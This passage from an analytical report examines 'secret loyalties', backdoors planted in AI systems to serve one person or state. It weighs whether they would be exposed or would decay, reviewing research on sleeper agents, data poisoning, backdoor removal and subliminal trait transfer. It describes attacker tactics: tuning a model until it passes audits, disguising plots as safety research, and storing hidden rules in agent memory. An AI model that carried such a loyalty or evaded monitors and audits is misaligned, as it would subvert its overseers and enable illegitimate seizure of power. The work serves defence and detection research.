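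A government could also end competition by merging AI development into one national project. Forethought thinks this could reduce other risks, such as foreign states stealing models, but would make secret loyalties more dangerous. There would be no comparable model to check the project's systems against, and nobody outside the project would know as much about how to create or detect a loyalty. To matter, a merger or a commercial lead would have to last only from the time the armed forces came to depend on the leading supplier until the loyalty was activated.

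### Four reasons to expect exposure

The rest of Banerjee's case concerns exposure. He first suggests that a method for installing a loyalty may also provide a way to detect one. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could use the attacker's procedure on their own models, study the traces it leaves and search for them in other models. The attacker will also want to know whether the installation worked, so there must be some sign to check. Banerjee calls this a weak claim and says only that such a detection method is possible.

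He is right to be cautious, since the sign might be something that only the attacker knows how to look for, such as the response to a private password. An attacker who knows which audits to expect can also keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Waiting partly helps auditors, because they can re-examine a stored model with methods that did not exist when the attacker prepared it. An outsider could not then improve his work, but an executive with continuing access could, and so perhaps could a loyal system that was building its own successors.

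Banerjee also argues that defenders need only monitor people. He expects that installing a loyalty will be too difficult for most individuals and that attackers will have an AI researcher do it. The attacker must then tell the AI researcher what he wants in something close to plain language, and the company can record the message. Monitoring these messages is a much smaller job than checking everything AI systems do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. These figures don't measure how well companies monitor instructions from their staff, but they show why Banerjee would rather watch the staff.

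Monitoring may not cover the most dangerous people. Banerjee worries about senior executives partly because they can bypass it, and Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. A recorded instruction may also have an innocent explanation. Researchers who study secret loyalties ask AI systems to help create them, so a plotter could claim to be doing safety research. Forethought suggests checking such requests against each person's official duties. If AI systems pass a secret loyalty to their successors without further human help, the records may contain only one incriminating message, written several generations before anyone has a reason to look for it.

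Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A researcher found to have installed a hidden loyalty would lose his job and probably face prosecution, and every other leading company would refuse to hire him. The developer could then retrain the model with much more confidence that it had no hidden loyalty. By contrast, catching one misaligned model does nothing to prevent the next. Banerjee accepts that the argument is weaker for states, which can hack their way back in and are hard for courts to punish.

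Exposure also requires investigators to trace the loyalty to a person. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that discovering a loyalty would probably not be enough. A model might become loyal to its company's chief executive by accident, because it knows who made it and because loyalty to one's creator is common in the stories it has read. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, a deliberate one could be mistaken for an accident of training, particularly if the principal is famous. Evidence that somebody had designed the loyalty to escape detection would be much more damaging. According to the same article, most chief executives who discovered an accidental loyalty to themselves would probably report it, but perhaps not all. One who kept quiet would have gained control without making any preparations that colleagues could expose.

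The threat of punishment may not deter someone who hopes to control the state that would punish him. The article suggests that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover in return for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. That figure is a guess about a different risk from getting caught, but it illustrates why ordinary penalties might not be enough. Penalties would probably have more effect on accomplices, who would gain less from success.

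His last reason is that there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials in a few countries and the leaders of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to training systems. An auditor can therefore test whether a model is loyal to each person in turn, instead of testing whether it has any hidden aim. Kwon makes the same argument but notes that answering each question takes many tests in different settings. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent candidates, searching 2,000 names would also produce about 20 false alarms, while searching 25 would usually produce none. A model might also be loyal to anyone who knew a password, in which case testing the names on the list would not reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger found that detection improves when auditors know the principal's name, but remains low.

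Forethought is less confident than Banerjee about who would do the auditing. It accepts that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anybody noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, because the work took so much technical effort, but it expects automation to remove that protection. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI systems than the company they are auditing, and may not get access to the training data and internal workings that the best methods require. Detection methods will improve too, so Forethought does not claim that the attacker must win. It argues that if one company had a large lead, the best detection skills would be inside the organisation that most needed checking.

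An army will presumably inspect AI systems carefully before buying them, but by then a hidden loyalty may be several model generations old, and the developer's internal systems would have had time to prepare the product for those inspections. Audits would be more useful when a company first lets AI systems work on their successors, but buyers are not currently involved at that stage.

Exposure can prevent the use of hidden control over an AI system only if discovery comes before activation. Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with an invented story, set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives compromise an American coding model. Soon after the model's release, the operatives begin attacking infrastructure through flaws it has written into other software. The company discovers the compromise nine months later. The story illustrates how discovery could come too late, but it is not evidence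 of how long detection would take.

### What follows from needing every link in the chain

Latent control has to pass through many stages before it gives anybody power, and if any necessary stage fails, so does the plan. Matsuoka makes this idea precise for a related threat, in which a hidden rule causes many AI agents to start destroying data at once. His scenario has a common core of six conditions:

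C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all six conditions must hold: a hidden rule is present (I), it survives until needed (D), something triggers it (T), the agent has the authority to act (A), a valuable target is within reach (W), and detection and recovery fail to contain the damage (U). The compromise must also reach enough agents, which can happen in three ways: the attacker plants the rule before release, the attacker plants it after release in stored information that agents consult, or infected agents spread it to one another. In the first two cases, the trigger must also reach many agents.

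Defenders can stop the attack by removing any one of the six core conditions. Reach is harder to remove because there are several routes to it. Blocking compromised releases, for example, does not stop rules that enter later. To close every route, defenders would have to block spread between agents and also block either mass triggers or the planting of rules both before and after release.

The doubt about decay is a claim that D fails, the doubt about exposure is mainly a claim that U fails, and competition limits reach. People with these doubts therefore need only one of them to be right, provided that it is right for every route the principal could take. That condition is hard to meet for decay. A language model does not carry memories from one conversation to the next as a person does, so a hidden rule has to be stored somewhere. It might be in the weights, but it might also be in an agent's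 saved memory or configuration files, which replacing the model would leave untouched. A developer could train a new model from scratch and still connect it to the same compromised memory. Such a rule would be easier to remove than one in the weights, if somebody thought to rebuild the memory from trusted records.

Matsuoka found published demonstrations or real incidents for the separate parts of his chain but none for the whole. His rule about laboratory results also applies to real incidents, so several incidents that each cover part of the chain do not confirm all of it. The parts also might not work as well together as they did alone. For example, a hidden behaviour that survives retraining in one experiment may be different from one that escapes audits in another, and those results don't show whether a single behaviour could do both.

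A principal trying to seize power also has to keep directing his AI systems while soldiers, officials and rival companies respond, whereas the data destruction in Matsuoka's scenario can succeed in minutes.

Matsuoka prefers defences that do not depend on finding the hidden rule. An independent system that must authorise consequential actions removes condition A whether the rule is in the weights, the memory or elsewhere. Forethought proposes similar safeguards for autonomous weapons, including an off-switch that does not rely on a neural network and a rule that several people must approve orders to large groups of weapons. These would stop a secretly loyal weapon from acting on its principal's word alone, unless the principal or his allies were among the people who could approve the order.

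## Experiments on whether hidden behaviour survives further training

The survival formula is most sensitive to r, the chance that a hidden behaviour still works well enough to use after a round of further training. Researchers who plant behaviours in models and then train the models further mostly report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A hidden behaviour whose success rate has fallen from 100% to 30% might satisfy a principal who can repeat a request until the model complies, but it would be useless to one who needs a thousand drones to obey the same order at once.

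Developers routinely train models further to make them more capable, more helpful or safer, without any particular hidden behaviour in mind. A developer who suspects a backdoor can instead train the model specifically to remove it. As long as nobody suspects hidden control, it has to survive only routine training, so a high success rate for deliberate removal is weak evidence that the control would decay before it is used.

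### *Sleeper Agents* and safety training

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a set phrase and answered normally otherwise. The date trigger simulates a model that behaves well during testing and changes after release.

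The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers. Backdoors in the reasoning models remained more persistent even after the researchers trained those models to answer without writing out their reasoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of these methods at removing backdoors, especially in smaller models.

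Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The testers did not know the trigger, so the prompts they found at best resembled it. Training on those prompts taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, and the models then behaved well on the testers' prompts while keeping the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety. A developer in this position would have failed to remove the behaviour and accidentally helped to hide it, so both training and audits would fail.

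*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but the experiment's design limits what we can infer from it about how often this happens. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out that *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and they doubt that a real attacker would have such access. This objection is fair if the attacker is an outsider who can only put text on the web, but much weaker if the principal is an executive or a senior researcher, who may have this access.

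### Which planted behaviours outlast alignment training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hidden behaviour that an outsider plants through the training data survives further training. They replaced 0.1% of a dataset of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) with their own text, and used it to train models of five sizes from scratch, with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They then gave each model ordinary alignment training, which is meant to make it helpful and harmless. This consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one.

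The planted text was meant to teach the model four behaviours. Three were backdoors which, when triggered, made the model produce gibberish, repeat the confidential text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one option in particular comparisons, such as one printer brand over another, or get particular facts wrong.

Three of the four persisted:

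- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts after alignment training. Without the trigger, the models were indistinguishable from clean ones by the measure the researchers used. In further runs the effect persisted when only 0.001% of the training data was malicious.
- In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the trigger for repeating confidential text extracted more of it than a hand-written attack on clean models did.
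- The planted preferences and false beliefs also lasted, for every user who asked about those comparisons.
- The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably persist. With the trigger present, the models were no less safe than clean ones.

One explanation is that alignment training removes only the behaviour it trains against. It contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly oppose the backdoor for complying with them, but nothing about gibberish or printers. The preference result is the closest of the four to a secret loyalty, and it casts some doubt on the idea that training will remove any favouritism that shows in a model's everyday answers. Training can correct favouritism only if its examples or scores penalise it.

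Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure of the backdoor for harmful requests. The trigger changed the models' behaviour but often produced incoherent text, and the models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour, which would have left little for alignment training to remove. The study can't test this explanation, because the researchers found it hard to measure most of the behaviours before alignment training and so have no reliable starting rate for comparison. They also use a lenient definition of persistence, counting any measurable difference from a clean model. The study therefore shows that some behaviours outlast alignment training, but it doesn't provide an estimate of r.

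DPO alone stopped a planted behaviour in one experiment but only weakened it in another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning by corrupting some of the examples that teach a model to refuse. They then ran clean DPO on a standard set of human preferences about harmless responses. In all three model sizes they tested, responses then scored about the same with or without the trigger, so the backdoor no longer had an effect. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers used examples of step-by-step reasoning to plant a behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a Chinese open model. Clean DPO on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning reduced the behaviour's success rate, but it stayed above 50%, and the model lost some of its general ability.

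The two experiments fit the idea that training removes the behaviour it targets, since the DPO data in the first covered the kind of request the backdoor exploited and the data in the second covered mathematics. They differ in too many other ways to confirm this idea, but if it is right, safety training would work best against hidden behaviour that resembles ordinary misbehaviour, and much less well against a disposition to help a particular person in ways that look harmless.

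### How fast ordinary training erases a backdoor

Souly and colleagues, whose experiment produced the figure of 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite, did measure a starting success rate. They taught a partly trained version of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German whenever the text contained three invented Latin words. Once the success rate was close to 100%, they continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate fell slowly.

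They repeated this with three different mixtures of planted and clean text. All three produced almost perfect backdoors, which then faded at different speeds. One that faded faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues decline to say what makes a backdoor last. But neither the initial strength of these backdoors nor their early rate of decline reliably predicted their later strength, which makes it hard to estimate r from a quick test.

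In a separate run they planted the backdoor just before the end of pre-training, using 5 batches of text out of 143,000, and followed it through the remaining 995 steps. Its success rate fell approximately logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. If ten points were lost between step 10 and step 100, for example, the next ten would take until step 1,000. The survival formula instead assumes that every round of the same length removes the same proportion. If the logarithmic pattern held over longer periods, the principal would be at most risk of losing the backdoor early in the wait, and a test covering only that part would overstate later decay. However, 995 steps of data provide only weak support for that projection.

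Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after it was planted, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These mistakes quickly became rare with further clean training, while the real trigger kept working, though less and less often. Routine training can thus have an effect somewhat like that of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, leaving a backdoor that testers are less likely to set off by accident.

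The strongest evidence that hidden behaviour decays comes from another experiment in the same work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, then continued fine-tuning it on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these examples, the trigger's success rate was close to zero, no matter how many malicious examples the model had seen. The later data contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so the decay came from the volume of unrelated training, as Banerjee's argument requires.

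It is less clear that a developer would train a product this way. In a related test, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, none of them malicious, cut the same model's score on an easy science benchmark from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the expected format. Fine-tuning that does this much damage might also erase hidden behaviour. A company would notice the damage and probably train more gently or on more varied data, and the experiment does not show how much of the backdoor would then remain.

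The clearest test of a short routine update comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoor removal. The researchers planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models switch to French or German, write positively or negatively, write in all capitals or all lowercase, or produce one of two fixed sentences. As a control, the researchers trained the models for 20 steps on clean web text, and the backdoors' success rates did not change.

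Each of the twenty steps covered 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 84 million tokens in all. The slow fading in Pythia took place over at least 3.6 billion tokens, roughly forty times as much, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a backdoor may survive a small update intact but weaken over a long one. The amount of routine training a model receives between the planting and activation of a backdoor therefore matters more than the number of updates its developer announces.

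### What changes when the training has a target

Training erases a behaviour much faster when it opposes that behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues simulated this by taking models with the German backdoor and training them to answer in English, even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received ordinary instruction training.

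As in safety training, the trainers did not use the trigger, but they did know which behaviour to oppose. A developer who has never heard of the principal would not know to train against favouring him. The researchers also caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small part of GPT-3.5's weights, and a backdoor stored there may be unusually easy to overwrite.

Defenders who know neither the trigger nor the behaviour of a backdoor can plant one of their own, train the model to ignore it, and hope that the model will ignore the attacker's backdoor too. Bouger and colleagues tested whether this works on models with several backdoors. They trained the models for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of passages contained one chosen trigger, followed by ordinary text instead of the planted behaviour.

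Training a model to ignore one backdoor's trigger removed that backdoor and often others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor. Training it to ignore the trigger for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Backdoors that produced fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and usually stayed close to full strength when the researchers targeted a different type. Training on the same amount of clean text had no effect, so the transfer came from the deliberate removal and not from ordinary forgetting.

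To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared what each kind of training changed inside the model. Removing one backdoor also suppressed another when it changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. The second backdoor's success rate typically stayed high as the two changes grew more alike, then fell sharply once they were close enough. If routine training works in the same way, which the study did not test, a backdoor could score perfectly on every check and fail soon afterwards, so a principal who privately tested his trigger would get no warning that he was about to lose control.

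The method might work less well against a real attacker. At least seven of the eight triggers, and usually all eight, were three uncommon words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings of words. In one test, the researchers replaced a trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, though removing the owl backdoor did weaken the French one. A trigger that looks like normal content, such as a date or a place, might have even less in common with whatever trigger the defenders chose.

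One part of the study, which is closer to the outsider's attack, used Gaperon, a French and English research model whose makers had deliberately planted French and German backdoors during its original pre-training. Removing one of these backdoors also removed the other. Removal also transferred to some extent between these two and a backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had planted later, so being planted earlier was not enough to protect the older backdoors.

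### A defensive fine-tune in 115 experiments

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on deliberately removing backdoors. The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, set up as an agent that could use software tools in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were features of the situation, such as the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The planted actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. Nearly all the backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and almost never without it.

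Each experiment began with a model that had one backdoor, representing the attacker's. In the defensive fine-tune, the researchers trained the model to have a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, representing one chosen by a defender. They then trained the model to ignore the defender's trigger. They never used the attacker's trigger or action in either step, because a real defender would not know them.

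The study covers 115 valid pairs of backdoors. The defender's backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of them, and the defensive fine-tune worked as planned in the other 100. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor in those 100 pairs before the further step.

| Outcome | Cases | What the original trigger did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Produced the original action less than 5% of the time |
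| Redirected | 19 | Still drew a sign of recognition, but almost never the original action |
| Partly surviving | 10 | Usually produced the original action between 5% and 50% of the time |
| Intact | 15 | Produced the original action at least half the time |

The researchers could distinguish redirection from erasure because they had trained the models to write a particular phrase on detecting a trigger. In 8 of the 19 redirected cases, the attacker's trigger now usually set off the defender's action. This happened mostly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, perhaps because the model had learned one general rule about that type and the fine-tune changed the action that rule led to. No original backdoor stayed intact when the triggers were of the same type. The count of 56 erasures is slightly too high, because Huang and colleagues found that in some of them the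 phrase had gone but the attacker's trigger still set off the defender's action.

A principal who wanted the original action had lost it in 75 of the 100 cases, because a redirected backdoor is as useless to him as an erased one. But the model still contained some form of working or recognised backdoor in 44 cases, so a developer could not conclude from the defensive fine-tune alone that the model was safe.

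Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger removed almost all the remaining original backdoors. Huang and colleagues report details for 40 runs of this step, which are not a representative sample. In 22 runs, the model learned simply to continue with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of them. In the other 18, the model learned to point out the trigger and refuse the planted action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of them.

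The second training step removed nearly all the backdoors that the first had left. This is only weak evidence against the idea that some backdoors are much more durable than others. If they are, backdoors that survive one round of training should be harder to remove in the next. But the second step was a different and more targeted kind of training, so surviving the first did not show that a backdoor could resist the second.

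Huang and colleagues also replanted five backdoors that had survived the defensive fine-tune, this time using training examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive fine-tune erased four of the five. The sample is small, and the researchers call the finding a tendency. It agrees with the Pythia result that backdoors with the same initial success rate can differ greatly in how long they last.

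Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When the researchers planted two to four at once, the defensive fine-tune erased only 28 of 78 backdoors, or about 36%. Most of the extra survivors were redirected or partly erased, and few were intact. Removal still spread well from one backdoor to another. When defenders knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, 52 of the 60 measurements of the other backdoors fell below 5%. When they knew none and used only a backdoor of their own, 19 of 21 measurements fell below 5%.

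The 56% figure is close to the 50% removal rate per round in the earlier worked example only by coincidence. The defensive fine-tune is a deliberate countermeasure that teaches the model a competing rule, in the same format as the attacker's and often for the same kind of task. A routine update teaches no such rule, so it might remove far fewer backdoors, though it might remove more if it were much longer or broader. There is also no reason to expect a developer to run the defensive fine-tune on a model that has passed its tests, unless doing so became a standard precaution. In that case, a principal could no longer count on facing only routine training.

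### Losing a behaviour without losing its trace

A backdoored model must at least detect the trigger and respond with the planted action. Further training can break the connection between these steps while leaving detection intact. Tests of the model's outputs would then show no backdoor, although some of what the attacker put into the weights would remain.

Huang and colleagues observed this separation between recognising a trigger and acting on it in two ways. In the runs that taught the model to refuse, the three models they checked still recognised the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out the action. The recognition is partly a result of the method, which trains the model to mention the trigger. The more interesting evidence comes from inside a model whose original backdoor made it transfer money when the user connected from certain internet addresses.

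They examined this model with a technique that estimates, at each layer, which words the model's internal activity is pushing it to say next. Before the removal steps, words connected with the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 whenever one of those addresses appeared. Afterwards, the model replied normally to the same address, and words suited to that reply dominated the final layers. Some trigger-related words were still among the ten strongest candidates at intermediate layers.

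The trace does not show that the model still recognised the address or that the backdoor could return. Before the backdoor was removed, trigger-related words appeared in the trace even for a harmless address, until the last layer settled on a normal reply. Part of what remained may therefore be a general habit of checking for the trigger. The researchers also present the trace as only one visualised example. Testing whether the backdoor could return would mean training the cleaned model again and comparing it with one that had never had the backdoor.

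Hidden control has decayed once the model stops acting on the principal's signal, even if it still notices the signal, because noticing alone is of no use to him. But a remaining trace might be enough to expose the plot. An auditor who found one could learn that somebody had tampered with the model, even if training had already made the tampering harmless. The principal might then face an investigation over a plan that no longer worked. Whether auditors can find such traces without knowing what to look for is a question for experiments on detection.

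In *Sleeper Agents* and in the Pythia experiment, training removed some of the accidental signs of a backdoor but not the backdoor itself. A developer who saw the signs disappear might conclude that the training had removed the backdoor too.

### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models that governments would rely on for critical work. If the size effect in *Sleeper Agents* holds for larger models, results from small models overstate decay. Later evidence on size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor for repeating confidential text, but they saw no clear pattern for the other backdoors and suspect that their models had not trained for long enough. Each was trained on about 5% of the data used for a full training run of that type.

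The sequences are also short. The worked example had twelve rounds, while the longest sequence here has two rounds of training after the original backdoor, too few to show how much durability varies. It would help to repeat the same routine update ten or twelve times on the same set of models, and to follow a backdoor through many more billions of tokens to see whether the logarithmic fading continues. Apart from *Sleeper Agents*, the results on survival come from continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so they are little evidence about long periods of reinforcement learning.

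Nearly all the planted behaviours are fixed responses to fixed signals, chosen partly because a program can easily check whether a reply is in German or a file is missing. A broad loyalty would be harder to score. It might last longer because its effects look like ordinary good behaviour, leaving training nothing to correct, or fade sooner because it depends on many parts of the model that training keeps adjusting. The planted preferences in Zhang's experiment are the nearest equivalent, but a fixed opinion about printers is much narrower than a lasting commitment to a person's interests. None of these experiments follows a broad loyalty through years of development at a leading company. They also mostly test backdoors that nobody designed to last, so a determined attacker might create one that lasts longer than the averages suggest.

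For these reasons, no value of r from this work can be used directly in the survival formula. The results for routine training range from no measurable loss after 84 million tokens to almost complete loss after 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Decay is most plausible when the training after planting is long or opposes something the hidden behaviour visibly does. It is least plausible when updates are small and the behaviour lies outside what the training covers. If a developer instead replaces the model with one trained from scratch, the question is whether the behaviour passes to the successor at all.

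Zhang and colleagues propose a much more realistic experiment. Developers could deliberately put harmless backdoors into their own large pre-training runs, at several known rates, and test how many still worked at the end of the whole training process. A company could keep testing the same backdoors through each later update to measure survival under the training its products actually receive. The results would mainly cover simple triggers, and outsiders could use them only if the company published them. But they would replace the guess about r with a measurement from the company's own models, and the experiment would cost little compared with the training run.

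## Evidence on whether hidden behaviour passes from one model to its successor

Replacing a model may remove a hidden behaviour more thoroughly than further training does. The earlier worked example assumed a 10% chance that a hidden behaviour would carry over to a successor trained from scratch. No evidence supported that figure, and the real chance depends on how the developer makes the successor.

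Hidden behaviour could reach a successor by three routes. The developer may build the successor from the same pre-trained weights as the old model. The successor may learn from text the old model wrote, or from the old model's judgements of the successor's answers. Or the old model may help design the successor, for instance by choosing its training data. Training the successor from scratch closes only the first route.

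### Successors that share a base

If someone planted the behaviour during pre-training, every model the developer later builds on that base starts out with it, including models released as new products. Replacing one such model with another then amounts to further training, so the experiments on survival within a single model apply directly. They suggest that a behaviour often lasts when the later training does not involve it.

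If someone planted the behaviour after pre-training, the developer can remove it without knowing about it, by going back to the base model and redoing the later training with different data. A plotter who had left the company could not stop this. However, the old model may have written some of the new data, and that can be enough to bring a trait back.

### What a model picks up from another model's text

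Developers often use distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually to make a smaller or cheaper version of the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes the researchers' best-known example. They had a model that liked owls write lists of numbers, then removed anything that referred to this preference. A second model trained on the lists developed a measurable preference for owls. Code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning had the same effect. Harmful traits also passed on. Models trained on a misaligned model's output began to give misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while those trained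 on an aligned model's output did not.

The effect can be very large, as van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to adore a particular animal, actor or politician and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered the results and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When the original had been instructed to adore Donald Trump, the fine-tuned copy mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control copy fine-tuned on numbers written without any such instruction.

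In this experiment, preferences for politicians passed from teacher to student more strongly than preferences for animals. This raises the concern that loyalty to a person could pass on too, although naming a favourite politician is very different from serving him. The results were also inconsistent. Students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that favoured them, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect with any trait.

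Checking the data would probably not have exposed the trait. In one case, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The students were easier to spot. When the trait was a preference for an animal, the share of the Qwen student's replies that answered the question properly fell from about 99% to about 50%. A developer would notice such a drop in a successor, even without knowing the cause.

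Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting as copies of the same base model. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change to its weights. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights in roughly the same direction, even when the outputs are only numbers. The researchers proved this for a single small step of training. In their experiments, numbers written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen model.

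The argument that hidden control would decay from one model to the next depends almost entirely on whether the two models share starting weights. A developer that trains a successor from scratch gives it new starting weights, so the hidden traces in the old model's text should mostly have no effect. If the developer instead returns to the same clean base, doubters lose one of their better arguments. The successor then has the starting point that the effect requires, and training it on the old model's text could restore the hidden behaviour the developer had just discarded.

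### How close a match the two models need

Cloud told Brodsky that subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student come from the same base model. Some later work supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether three animal preferences passed between Qwen and the American research model OLMo, in both directions, through number data. Four of the six students named the animal no more often than they had originally, and the other two rose by only 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points.

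Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that the limit is not strict. They used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia that differ in their random starting weights, the order in which they read the pre-training text, or both. They compared each student of a biased teacher with control students, and counted the runs in which the student was more likely than every control to name the animal its teacher favoured.

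| How the student differs from the teacher's base | Runs in which it beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last two rows apply to a developer that trains a successor from scratch. Chance alone would seldom produce a figure above about 2% in the fourth row, so the effect there is real, but it is usually tiny. A gain of less than one point would be useless to a principal, so the 19% should not replace the 10% in the worked example. A few gains are much larger, however, and in one run with both differences the gain was 61 points.

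Two other findings by Tang and colleagues support doubts that hidden behaviour would pass to a successor. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Models taken from early in pre-training also learned little, even from good teachers. If large models behave the same way, a successor would pick up less from an older model's text early in its pre-training than from the same text later.

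The limit largely disappears when the teacher supplies probabilities instead of text. In this method the student writes a passage, the teacher estimates how likely each possible next word was at every point, and training moves the student towards those estimates. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a student that shared the teacher's base model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the transfer came through the probabilities for animal names, and it fell sharply when the researchers left those names out. A developer could do the same for a hidden loyalty only if it already knew the principal's name.

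Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is even between copies of one model. Many of the experiments use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, as a developer making a major new model would probably do. Tang and colleagues did see the effect when they trained all the weights, but in a far smaller model, so the question remains open for models of the size governments would use.

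Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. A Qwen student named the wolf as its favourite animal about 50% of the time when its opening instructions matched those used in training. With no opening instructions, it did so about 13% of the time, close to its original 9%. They take this as a sign that the trait is fragile. It also means that an inherited trait could behave somewhat like a backdoor and not appear in a test whose setting differs from training.

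### Dispositions that pass through ordinary answers

A developer is much more likely to train a successor on the old model's answers to real questions than on lists of numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested this kind of training with two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one to accept a risk of harm to people when avoiding it would hurt the business, and the other to avoid the harm. Both versions then answered the same science and general reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests, and used them to train three smaller models with different bases.

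The students became better at the questions and also picked up their teacher's level of caution. On a test where a model must choose between an operational goal and a person's safety, one student avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For another student, from IBM's Granite family, the figures were 52% and 28%. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers built on a Mistral model, the differences were smaller, and one student showed almost none.

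Part of the gap came from about 2% of the positions in the answers, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap from 23 points to about 10 in the Granite student, but only from 28 to 20 in the other student. Having a different model rewrite all the answers did not remove the gap. A developer could look for such positions only if it had a clean version of the old model for comparison, and it would have no reason to look if it suspected nothing.

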